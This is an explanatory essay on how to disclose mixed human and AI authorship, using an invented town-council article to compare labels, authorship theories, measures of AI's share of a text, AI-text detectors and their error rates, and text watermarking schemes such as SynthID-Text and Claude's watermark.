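# Accurate disclosure of mixed human and AI authorship

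## What a disclosure of AI's part in a work claims

A disclosure of AI use is any statement, by a person or a tool, that an AI system had a part in making a work. It can be a tag under a photograph, a line at the foot of a news story, a sentence in a paper's acknowledgements, or a signal, readable only by software, inside a file. Newsrooms, academic journals, social media platforms and lawmakers have begun to ask for such statements because generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) has become an ordinary tool. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026), a proposal for a voluntary scale of AI involvement, cites industry analyses in which up to 74% of newly published web pages contained some AI-generated content.

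A work has mixed authorship when both a person and an AI system contributed words, images, ideas, structure or checking to it. Often the person drafts and the model corrects, or the model drafts and the person discards half of it. People find these works harder to describe than, for example, a poem that a model wrote from a one-line request.

Take an article about a town council meeting, an invented case but an unremarkable one:

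- A local reporter interviewed people, wrote 600 words in Portuguese from those interviews and took a photograph.
- An AI assistant, a program that carries out written requests, translated her text into English and added a 150-word summary.
- An AI image tool removed a parked car from the photograph and filled the gap.
- An editor checked everything before the newspaper published it.

If the newspaper prints "Made with AI" under the headline, the label is true. But readers could take it as the answer to any of three questions, and the correct answer for this article is different for each.

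### Origin, authorship and responsibility

Origin is where the words or pixels came from. Authorship is whose ideas and judgement the work expresses. Responsibility is who must defend, correct or withdraw the work when somebody complains.

| Part of the article | Origin | Authorship | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English body text | The AI assistant, working from the reporter's Portuguese | The reporter | The reporter and the newspaper |
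| Summary | The AI assistant | The reporter's findings, but the assistant's selection from them | The newspaper, whose editor approved it |
| Photograph | The camera, except for the patch where the car stood | The reporter | The reporter and the newspaper |

Even origin depends on how one counts, and two correct counts can differ widely. The assistant chose all of the roughly 750 words on the English page, so the page's word share (the fraction of its words that the AI chose) is 100%. If the translation counts as the reporter's own text, the share drops to 150 words in 750, or 20%.

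The author of a work need not be the person who chose its words. In many fields, the senior author of a paper guides the project and vouches for its integrity without writing any of it. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman et al., 2025) argues that a person who uses a language model can, under specific conditions, be an author in the same sense as that senior author. A person may also write every sentence while the system shapes the central angle, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) points out.

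Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, bases authorship on reasons: a person is the author if her judgement shaped how the work developed, even if she performed few of the steps by hand. Someone who delegates most of the execution can still be the author if she decides the theme, the structure and what to reject, whereas someone who enters many prompts may only be choosing among what the system offered. By this test the reporter is clearly the author of the translated text, since she decided whom to interview and what the story was. Authorship of the summary is harder to settle, because summarising means deciding what matters, and the assistant did that first. The editor's approval counts for something, though Cao denies that having the final say is enough to establish authorship. Outsiders can hardly apply this test, and the practical tool Cao offers is a list of questions for creators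 to ask themselves.

The sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles: an animator, who utters the words, an author, who composes them, and a principal, whose position they represent and who must account for them. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's text is its animator and principal. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies these roles to AI and renames the author the "designer", because a model can do much of the composing while a person remains the principal.

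For O'Driscoll and McGreal, the principal both has the ideas and answers for them. But in the town-council article, the newspaper answers for claims it did not originate. They therefore treat publishers as additional principals. Their example is a 2025 lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. On legal advice, the BBC cut a phrase about an American president from the recording before broadcasting it, and so came to share accountability for what its audience heard.

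Someone may take formal responsibility for a work and still be unable to answer for what it says. Ye uses "unowned judgment" for cases where AI has shaped a claim or decision and nobody is in a position to answer for it. In peer review, one reviewer might have a model polish her own criticisms, while another submits objections that a model produced and he could not defend. Both would tick the same box on a form that asks about AI use. The town-council editor could be closer to the second reviewer than the phrase "checked everything" suggests. An editor who reads no Portuguese can check the summary against the English text but cannot check the English text against what the reporter wrote, so only the reporter can vouch for that part.

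### Four ways for a label to go wrong

A label is a disclosure that readers can see. Labels go wrong in four ways, which do not always harm the same people.

A **missing label** leaves readers unaware that AI made or changed something, as when the newspaper prints the altered photograph without comment and readers take it for an untouched record. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, looked for this error on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Experts identified deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated or manipulated media that could pass as authentic, among posts on politically and socially sensitive subjects. Platforms had labelled only 33% of those deepfakes, which had a median of 160,000 views. The damage may extend to posts that contain no AI. Shane, Saltz and Leibowicz, in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, warn of an "implied un-manipulated effect",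 in which labels on some items may lead people to assume that everything else is genuine.

A false label attributes AI involvement to a work that had none. Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking organisation, found five images shared by politicians that a Google tool had flagged as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google has since updated the tool. The evidence is partly the posters' own word, so Full Fact describes the images as "apparently real". A false label harms the honest author, and the harm can go beyond embarrassment. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, lists demotion and removal by the platform among the possible consequences. Readers can make the same accusation without any software. Cable, in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, drafted an article by hand in a notebook, had ChatGPT transcribe it, and approved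 the copy-edits one at a time. She observes that a few supposed "AI tells", such as em dashes, can now make readers distrust a carefully researched text.

A label can correctly say that AI had a part in a work but misstate how large that part was or what it involved. Labelling the town-council article "AI-generated" would be this kind of error, as would "Translated with AI", which leaves out the machine-written summary. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, put "Made with AI" on photographs whose owners had used an AI tool for small jobs such as expanding a background. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) recounts that users objected to what they saw as a punishment for trivial edits, and Meta changed the wording to "AI Info". Overstating AI's part takes credit from the author, while understating it leaves the reader trusting the wrong part of the work.

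**Readers can misread a correct label.** A newspaper might accurately label an article "Translated and summarised with AI, checked by an editor", and a reader might still conclude that a chatbot invented the interviews. In *Understanding AI transparency*, a summary of research for the EU's AI Office, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) report that generic labels such as "AI-generated" often lead people to assume that AI authored the whole work. (On a partly human work, that wording also gives the wrong degree of AI involvement, so the label is partly at fault.) They also report that such labels make news seem less credible regardless of its quality. Readers may therefore dismiss sound reporting, and reporters may lose their audience. Milder wording may not prevent this. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), participants credited writers who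 had used AI for editing with less ownership than writers who had worked without AI. Whether that is a misreading is debatable, since an editing tool does choose some of the words.

All four errors also hurt people who never saw the mistake, because a label that is often wrong gives everyone a reason to ignore labels. This harm is harder to demonstrate. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared content; only a full-screen cover that people had to remove by hand significantly reduced exposure. This is evidence that people are indifferent to small labels, but it doesn't show that past errors are the reason, and some participants may have overlooked the labels. Whatever the cause, a newspaper that labels honestly gets little benefit from doing so.

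Any of four parties can make the disclosure, and any of them can get it wrong. The tool can attach a machine-readable mark, either a watermark in the content itself or Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about how a file was made and edited. The author can declare what she did. The platform or publisher decides what readers see, often relying on the tool's mark or the author's word. The law sets the threshold above which somebody must disclose at all. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, observed in 2025 that regulators had mostly focused on the developers of AI generators, although China had begun to require labels from platforms too. Since August 2026, EU law has also imposed duties on some users of the generators. None of these parties knows everything. In the town-council case, the image tool's record would cover only the car, and only the reporter knows what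 her interviewees said.

### The attribution fallacy

Crediting AI can also mislead by omission. Shane and colleagues describe an "attribution fallacy", in which naming AI as the author exaggerates what the technology can do and hides the people who did the rest of the work.

The best-known case is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine learning model, which sold at Christie's in 2018 for $432,500 against an estimate of $10,000. Christie's announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind", but Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* how much people had contributed. The Paris collective Obvious selected, printed and marketed the picture, and received all of the money. Robbie Barrat had written the code that Obvious apparently reused with light changes. Other researchers had invented the technique, and the model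 was trained on Renaissance paintings.

Epstein and colleagues then ran experiments on how people divide the credit. Participants read a description of how an AI artwork was made and rated the responsibility of everyone involved. Those who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility (4.75 on average, against 3.03 from the rest). They also gave more to the technologist who built the algorithm and to the crowd whose work had trained it, but no more to the artist, whose share of the credit therefore fell. That result is only a correlation, so in a further study the researchers varied the description. Some participants read about an artist using AI as a tool, others about an AI artist acting as an agent. The "agent" wording lowered the responsibility that people gave the human artist and raised the AI's and the technologist's. The effect on the artist was moderate, about 0.4 of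 a standard deviation judging from the test statistics, and participants were reading short descriptions of art, not news. Still, labelling the town-council article "Written by AI" would plausibly lower the responsibility that readers give the reporter.

The opposite omission is also possible. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) compare generative AI with word processors and cameras, which nobody lists as authors. They accept that the new tools can suggest and synthesise on a much larger scale, but argue that humans still do the decisive work of selecting and justifying. This is persuasive for the translation but less so for the summary, because a word processor would not have chosen which of the council's decisions a hurried reader learns about.

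### Why yes or no does not fit

A label that is either present or absent needs a threshold. If the threshold is low and the 74% figure is anywhere near right, a "contains AI" tag would appear on most new web pages and distinguish very little. A high threshold would let the translated article pass as made without AI. Any threshold can also separate two nearly identical works, while a lightly corrected essay and a wholly synthetic one may get the same label.

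Germani and Spitale describe a newsroom that uses software to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, which editors then choose from, rewrite and check. They ask whether a mark would apply to the transcript, the notes, the headlines or the article, a question with no good answer.

After the 2024 complaints, Meta suggested it would measure the amount of AI editing. That is an improvement, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of its importance. Leibowicz imagines a fake broadcast of President Biden in which AI generated a single word, a profanity, and notes that this could be enough to misrepresent him. Similarly, the parked car takes up a small part of the frame, and nobody would miss it in a story about the library budget, but it would be evidence if the council had met to discuss illegal parking in the square.

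*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* proposes graded levels instead, modelled on the car industry's levels of automated driving. The town-council article still has no obvious place on a single scale, because the machine chose many of its words but made few of the judgements. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) concludes that no one scale can capture the relevant distinctions, since correcting, translating, summarising and drafting have different implications for authorship and responsibility. The assistant translated four times as many of the reporter's words as its summary contained, but the translation left more of the judgement to her than the summary did.

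## Measuring the machine's share of a text

A graded label requires someone to measure AI's share of the text. They can compare the draft with the finished text, calculate how much the person's input determined the output, record the writing as it happens, or run a detector, software that estimates AI's share from style alone. Only a detector works without evidence from the writing process. Teachers, editors and readers seldom have that evidence, so they tend to rely on detectors.

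### Word share and edit distance

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, compute word share from a record of who produced each token (a word or a piece of one):

$$\text{word share} = \frac{\text{tokens by the AI}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

The hard part of measuring the machine's share is sorting the tokens by author. If an assistant corrects "vote" to "voted", the word is still partly the writer's. Dycke and colleagues put such tokens in a third category, "mixed", and their formula leaves them out of the numerator. A text in which AI had corrected half the words could therefore have a machine share of zero.

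Edit distance needs no ruling on who owns a word, only two versions of the text. The usual form, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, divide it by the length of the longer version, so that the result runs from 0 to 1:

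$$\text{edit ratio} = \frac{\text{word-level Levenshtein distance}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

If a writer drafts "The council vote to close library on Mondays" and an assistant returns "The council voted to close the library on Mondays", the assistant has substituted one word and inserted another. The longer version has nine words, so the ratio is 2/9, or 0.22. If the draft had been correct and the assistant had replaced "voted" with "refused", the ratio would be 1/9, or 0.11, half that of the grammar fix, even though the edit reverses the meaning.

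The result also depends on whether the edit is measured in characters or words. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, count the characters an editor deleted and inserted, then divide by the number of characters in the original. They prefer this because the smallest set of changes that turns one text into the other may not be the changes the editor made. For the grammar correction above, this gives 5 characters in 45 (counting the full stop), or 0.11, half the word-level figure.

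Word share also misses deletions. If an assistant deleted every councillor's objection from a story, all the remaining words would be the reporter's and the machine's share would be zero. Edit distance counts the deletion, but not work that leaves the text unchanged. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), in which 18 writers revised 1,057 AI-written paragraphs, treats edit distance as the amount of editing each writer did. That is reasonable for revision, but an editor who reads every line, rings the council to confirm the vote and changes nothing has an edit distance of zero.

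### How much the person's input determined

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from predictability instead of counting words. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the less probable the text, the more information it carries. If x is what the person supplied and y is the output, then:

$$I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

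$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

I(y) is the information in the output, and I(y|x) is the information that remains unexplained once the input is known. Their difference is the information that input and output share, so φ is the fraction of the output's information that came from the person. In an invented example, if a passage contains 1,000 bits and only 200 remain unexplained once the model has the writer's notes, φ is 0.8. A one-line request might leave 950 bits unexplained, for a φ of 0.05.

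Computing φ requires the person's complete input and the probability of every token in the output, both with and without that input. ChatGPT does not provide those probabilities, so Xie and colleagues substituted an open model's probabilities for those of the model that wrote the text. The order of their test cases did not change.

Those cases came from paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, 2,000 of each. A model either polished the full text or wrote a new one from its summary, its title or (except for poems) its subject, and φ fell in that order. Human judges compared 1,500 pairs of outputs, and their judgment of which had more human contribution matched φ in 95.93% of them. But the test included only pairs whose φ differed by more than 0.1, which made agreement easier, and the disagreements clustered where the gap was under 0.2. So φ can separate polishing from writing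 a new text, but a gap as small as 0.55 against 0.60 is weak evidence that one text has more human contribution than the other.

A bigger weakness seems to be that φ counts everything in x as the person's contribution, whoever wrote it. A reporter who pasted in a council press release would score as well as one who pasted in her own notes. φ also leaves out the judgement of someone who reads twenty drafts and keeps one, since that judgement appears nowhere in x. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing can be significant creative input, and warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality.

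Another version covers cases where the input is missing. It assumes that the person's input made the output reasonably likely, and calculates the least information that input could have contained. Agreement with the judges dropped only slightly, to 92.87%, though some estimates fall below zero.

### Writing logs

A log kept during writing removes the need to reconstruct afterwards how the text was produced. Grammarly, which sells writing software, announced a logging tool called Authorship in August 2024. It runs in Google Docs and Microsoft Word, and Grammarly says it sorts text into what was typed by a person, generated by AI, modified with AI, pasted from a known or unknown source, and edited by Grammarly or a spelling checker. The writer can share a breakdown of these categories, and Grammarly also offers a colour-coded copy of the text and a replay of the whole session.

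The percentages depend on how Grammarly categorises the text. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that text a writer had put through Grammarly's own "humanizer" used to appear under "Typed by a Human". A student could paste in an AI essay, humanise it and receive a report that credited the result to her typing. Grammarly has since moved such text to "Copied from a Source", under a subheading for AI-generated or AI-rephrased text. It still counts its own spelling and grammar corrections as typing, a choice that seems defensible.

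A third category, "Unknown", covers text that predates the recording, text pasted from outside the browser, and (as of December 2025) text that Google's Gemini generates inside the document. Plagiarism Today advises treating it as inconclusive. Students can also stop the recording at any time, according to Tarleton State University's *Grammarly for Education*.

No log covers what happens outside the document. If somebody reads AI text off a phone and types it in, the log records only that they typed it. A log would make the opposite error with Cable's handwritten article, showing it as AI output because ChatGPT transcribed it. Dycke and colleagues ran into this problem even though they had built their own logging editor. They collected 452 texts and kept 362, discarding any into which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. They admit that the rule was too strict, but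 they had no way to tell which pastes were innocent.

### Detectors trained on edited text

Older detectors classified texts as either human or AI. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate how heavily AI had edited a text. Some of these researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection.

EditLens estimates how much AI has edited a text. Its developers collected human reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before the release of large language models in 2022. Three commercial models then edited these texts, following 303 prompts that ranged from "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text" to "Make this an A paper". The developers scored each edit by turning both versions into numerical representations of their meaning and measuring the distance between them. They treated a distance of 0.03 or less as still human and 0.15 or more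 as fully AI-generated. EditLens learned to predict this score from the edited version alone, so it doesn't need the original draft when in use. Three experienced annotators compared pairs of edited texts, and their judgments of which had more AI editing agreed moderately well with the scores.

On about 6,000 held-out texts, EditLens sorted human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero, a competing product, and 73.0% for Pangram's existing detector. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a genre not in its training data, and to 0.850 on text from a model not used in training. The developers reported these figures themselves, and they made the test texts the same way as the training texts.

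*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates an overall score by multiplying scope, the proportion of words affected, by intensity, the average size of the change to those words. Very different edits can therefore get the same score. Light changes to 60% of the words at an intensity of 0.2 give 0.12, and so does a complete rewrite of 12% of them. MixDetect locates edited words fairly well but is much weaker on intensity. Its intensity estimates for individual replaced words correlate with the reference values at only 0.384. It doesn't score deleted words, since they have no position in the finished text.

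#### Lightly edited and humanised text

*SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports that a version of EditLens flagged 7.8% of texts with the slightest AI polish, 12.9% with minor polish and 65.1% with major polish. That gradient might suit a newspaper that permits proofreading. Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector, flagged under 2% at every level. A likely reason, according to Shan and colleagues, is that fully generated text has a more varied vocabulary and more evenly spread word frequencies than human text, while AI editing raises variety only a little and makes the frequencies less even. A detector built around generated text can therefore miss edited text.

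Commercial detectors can also overstate the machine's share of a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 published abstracts and tested the results with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. The researchers call these edits light, but their prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation.

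The researchers then ran the AI-written versions through a humaniser, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. More than 96% evaded both detectors. On these figures, a student who openly has a model improve her own abstract is more likely to be flagged than one who generates an abstract and disguises it. The experiment used only one humaniser and did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense. Pangram has since released a newer version.

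#### Text with no AI in it

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag untouched human writing. Neither product flagged any of Karr and colleagues' original abstracts from 2013–15. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors on 20,100 web pages from a control period, where any flag is presumably a mistake. Pangram 4 flagged two, while an open detector flagged 1,593. The "mixed" verdict, which is the one that matters for works of mixed authorship, is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for the "AI" labels of Pangram and GPTZero, but a much higher rate for Pangram when "mixed" also counts as AI use.

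Detector errors have most affected people writing in a second language. In a 2023 test of seven detectors, summarised in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one flagged nearly 98% of English-exam essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection, responded that the gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper adds that autistic writers may face the same suspicion, though the evidence so far is anecdotal.

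Park and colleagues have much more data, with 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each before and after a professional human edit. (One of the three researchers works for the company that did the editing.) On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 open detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. After human editing, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. MixDetect did better on a far smaller test of 86 sets of texts, where the average score barely changed between first and second human drafts. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero. Karr and colleagues tested both, but did not study multilingual writers.

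### The measures applied to the town-council article

The assistant's word share of the English page is 100%, even though every fact and nearly every idea is the reporter's. It would also be 100% for an article the assistant had invented from a one-line prompt, so word share does not distinguish the two cases. The edit ratio between her Portuguese and the English would be close to 1, since little besides names and figures would match.

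The information measure would give the two different scores. A model that has the Portuguese text can predict most of a faithful English version, so φ should be high for the translation. It should be lower for the summary, because the source doesn't determine which of the council's decisions to mention, and close to zero for the invented article. These predictions come from the formula, and Xie and colleagues tested no translations. The newspaper could check them with the reporter's draft and an open model, but a reader could not.

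A log of the English document would show 750 words of AI-generated or pasted text. If the reporter had also logged her Portuguese draft, that log would show 600 words of typing, but neither log would include the interviews.

A detector would probably flag the English page, but it is hard to say how reliably. None of the prompts used to train EditLens involve translation between languages, and Karr and colleagues left translation out. The summary is also only 150 words, half of Turnitin's minimum, and *SnapJudge* found that Pangram 4's detection rate depends heavily on length. The editor could run a detector on the Portuguese draft, but Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of the machine-written text in a non-English benchmark, so a clean result would be only modest evidence that a person wrote the draft.

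### Seven meanings of "AI text"

Dycke and colleagues argue that much of this research is hard to compare because it has no settled definition of what a detector should find. They identify five definitions in the literature and add two of their own, one based on content and one on the individual author. The result for the town-council article depends on which definition is used.

| Definition | What a detector should flag | The English article |
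| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | The whole text, if the AI's share passes a threshold | All of it |
| Boundary | AI passages between a fixed number of switches | A poor fit, since no human passage remains |
| Sentence | Each sentence that is mostly AI's words | Every sentence |
| Intent | AI sentences whose prompt broke a policy | Depends on whether the newspaper allows translation and summaries |
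| Content | AI sentences whose content broke a policy, such as supplying a key idea | Little or none of the body, perhaps part of the summary |
| Membership | Wording absent from a body of human writing | Depends on the comparison texts |
| Author | Wording unlike the named author's other writing | No answer unless she also writes in English |

The threshold share of AI text at which a document counts as "AI" is often unstated, though it can change a detector's score. When Dycke and colleagues varied this threshold between 10% and 50%, one detector's F1 score changed by at least 0.07 on every dataset and by as much as 0.8 on one.

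They also object that most test data imitates co-writing. Typically a model rewrites a human text in one go, or a program inserts AI sentences into it. For comparison, they had 99 people write in an editor that logged every prompt and change. These texts switched between human and AI wording 23 times on average, compared with fewer than 3 times in one synthetic dataset and about 50 in another.

On these logged texts, Pangram scored an F1 of 0.93 under the document definition and 0.25 under the intent definition. Its false-positive rate for whole documents was 15.5%, far above two pages in 20,100. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The researchers counted any verdict except "human" as "AI", but they counted texts that were up to half machine-written as human. A correct "mixed" verdict on a text that was 40% AI therefore counted as a false positive. Their data is also limited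 because the participants wrote under laboratory conditions and without the chat window that most people use.

EditLens predates the criticism but partly meets it. It scores the degree of AI editing and lets each institution choose its own threshold, and Thai and colleagues reject the idea that every word in an edited text has a single author. They also applied five successive AI edits to the same text and found that the score rose each time on average. But the training data consists mostly of what Dycke and colleagues object to, human texts each edited once by a single model, and Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the same data. The score also doesn't show the writer's intent. A request to translate and a request to supply an argument can leave similar amounts of AI wording, and only someone with the prompts can tell which one the writer made.

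## Watermarks in text that is partly AI-written

Style-based detectors have to guess which words a machine chose, and a watermark replaces some of that guesswork with a test. The AI system follows a hidden rule when it chooses between words that would work equally well, and software that has the rule can later check whether a text fits it. The test covers only word choice, so, like word share, it cannot distinguish the reporter's translated article from one that the assistant invented.

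### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and using a random number to choose among the likely ones. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and readers seldom care which one they get. When the text is watermarked, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look just as random, but anyone who knows pi could work out afterwards that the players had probably used it.

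Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, built for its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each new token:

1. Software feeds the last four tokens and the key into a hash function, which turns them into a number, the seed. The same inputs always give the same seed.
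2. The seed assigns a row of 0s and 1s to every token in the vocabulary. Without the key, these values look random.
3. The system draws a group of candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities. A likely word may appear in the group several times.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first value wins, and chance settles ties. The second round uses the second value, and so on until one token remains.

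Three rounds need eight candidates, and the 30 rounds that Dathathri and colleagues generally used would need over a billion, so in practice software computes the outcome without drawing them all. A word that the model would never use cannot win because it is never a candidate. With two candidates per match, each word also keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible seeds. To see whether users noticed a difference, the researchers compared user ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance.

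To test a text, the detector recomputes the seeds from the text and the key, then averages the values of the tokens that actually appear:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and g is the 0 or 1 that the seed r gives to token x in each round. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt, but it does need a reasonably long text in which the model had real choices between tokens. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice.

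### A simplified score for mixed text

The following calculation is an illustration, simpler than any scheme in use. Suppose that each token has a single yes-or-no value. In ordinary text the answer is "yes" half the time, and in text that the AI chose it is "yes" at a rate of 0.5 + d. If the AI chose a fraction f of T tokens, the text should contain f·d·T more "yes" values than chance would give. The standard deviation of the count, in unmarked text, is ½√T. Dividing one by the other gives the number of standard deviations by which the text stands out:

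$$z = \frac{f \cdot d \cdot T}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T}} = 2fd\sqrt{T}$$

A detector that tolerates one false alarm per 100 unmarked texts needs a z of about 2.3. The town-council page is roughly 1,000 tokens long and its summary roughly 200. With d set at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Text tested | f | T | Expected z | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The published page, where the AI chose every word | 1 | 1,000 | 6.3 | Over 99% |
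| The same page if the reporter had written the body in English and the AI only the summary | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | About 14% |
| A page of her own English in which the AI corrected 2% of the tokens | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.1 | About 1% |
| The summary alone | 1 | 200 | 2.8 | About 70% |

An AI-written summary is much easier to detect alone than inside a page of human prose. A detector could test each passage separately, but running five tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, gives nearly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. *TextSeal* (2026) proposes a localised watermark intended to help find marked passages inside longer texts.

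The AI-written fraction f also can't be determined from the score. A 1,000-token text of which AI wrote a fifth has the same expected z as a 40-token text that AI wrote entirely. Knowing the length helps, but dividing z by 2√T only gives the product f·d, and d changes with the subject and the model. An essay that is half AI could score the same as a fully AI-written report of the same length on a topic that left the model half as much freedom. Li Xiang, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's watermark, told Fan (2026), in the *China Science Daily* report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that a watermark is a lead for tracing a text's origin and cannot establish the human and AI shares, and the formula supports him. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, suggests instead that the strength of the mark might show how much Claude was used.

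SynthID-Text differs from the illustration in several ways. Each token carries up to 30 values instead of one, so it provides more evidence. Later rounds provide less than early ones because each round narrows the model's choice of token. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) therefore distinguishes the plain average from one that gives later rounds less weight. The equivalent of d also varies from word to word, and is zero where only one word fits. The system can leave a token unmarked if the same four preceding tokens have already occurred, which prevents repetitive loops.

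### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 to comply with EU law, which now requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. By November 2026, the help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed support for every Claude model numbered 5 or higher, as well as Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, and only partial support for four other older models. Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly it picks words.

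Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide and in all its products, including Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. EU law doesn't require marks on text for readers in Brazil, for example, but Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation.

Few people can check text for the watermark. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police forces, fact-checkers, media outlets, researchers and schools, and to companies that must verify their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that this leaves out most of the public. Search Engine Journal relays an argument for caution, which is that a public detector would help people check what they read but would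 also show anyone trying to remove the mark whether they had succeeded.

According to Anthropic, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but the mark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this." Anthropic adds on its help page that people may have changed the text, or combined it with other material, after Claude processed it.

### Translating and proofreading

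Translations carry the watermark because, according to Anthropic, Claude chooses every word. Claude did choose every English word in the council article, but the reporter's Portuguese narrowed its choices, so d is probably smaller for a translation than for free composition. If d were 0.05 in the translated body and 0.1 in the summary, z for the whole page would be 3.8, still comfortably detectable. Anthropic has published no detection rates for translations.

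Light proofreading mostly leaves no detectable watermark. Claude does produce the whole text again, token by token, but it copies nearly all of the words, so it has no choices there that could carry a watermark. Only the corrections can carry one, and many of those have one right answer, such as changing "vote" to "voted".

This is compatible with the help page's warning that text which people gave Claude to "proofread, translate, summarize" can carry a mark, because the warning concerns a possible result rather than the usual one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* repeated the warning, telling communications teams that press releases written by people could test positive after a clean-up. By the simplified score, with d at 0.1, an editing model would have to choose 37% of the tokens in a 1,000-token text for the mark to have an even chance of being detected.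 The figure falls to 12% for 10,000 tokens and to under 4% for 100,000 tokens, the length of a short book. So the kind of correction that goes undetected in a letter might be detected in a thesis.

People also use "proofread" for very different jobs. A model asked to fix the commas makes few word choices, whereas one asked to "make this read better" may replace half the sentences. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that output can carry the mark whenever Claude regenerates a person's prose, but not when a tool merely changes fonts or headings. The distinction is useful, though regeneration alone isn't enough to leave a mark if the model copies what it was given.

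The order of the work also affects how much of the mark is present. According to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, a person's text starts with little or no mark when Claude edits it, while Claude's text starts with a full mark and gradually loses it as a person edits. Translation can also add or remove a mark. If a person, or a tool with no watermark, translated the marked English article into Spanish, the mark would largely disappear because new words would replace the old ones.

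### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own text watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI would begin marking eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks, and that developers anywhere could switch the mark on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, because OpenAI is concerned about false positives and missed marks, though its tools for checking images and audio are public. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

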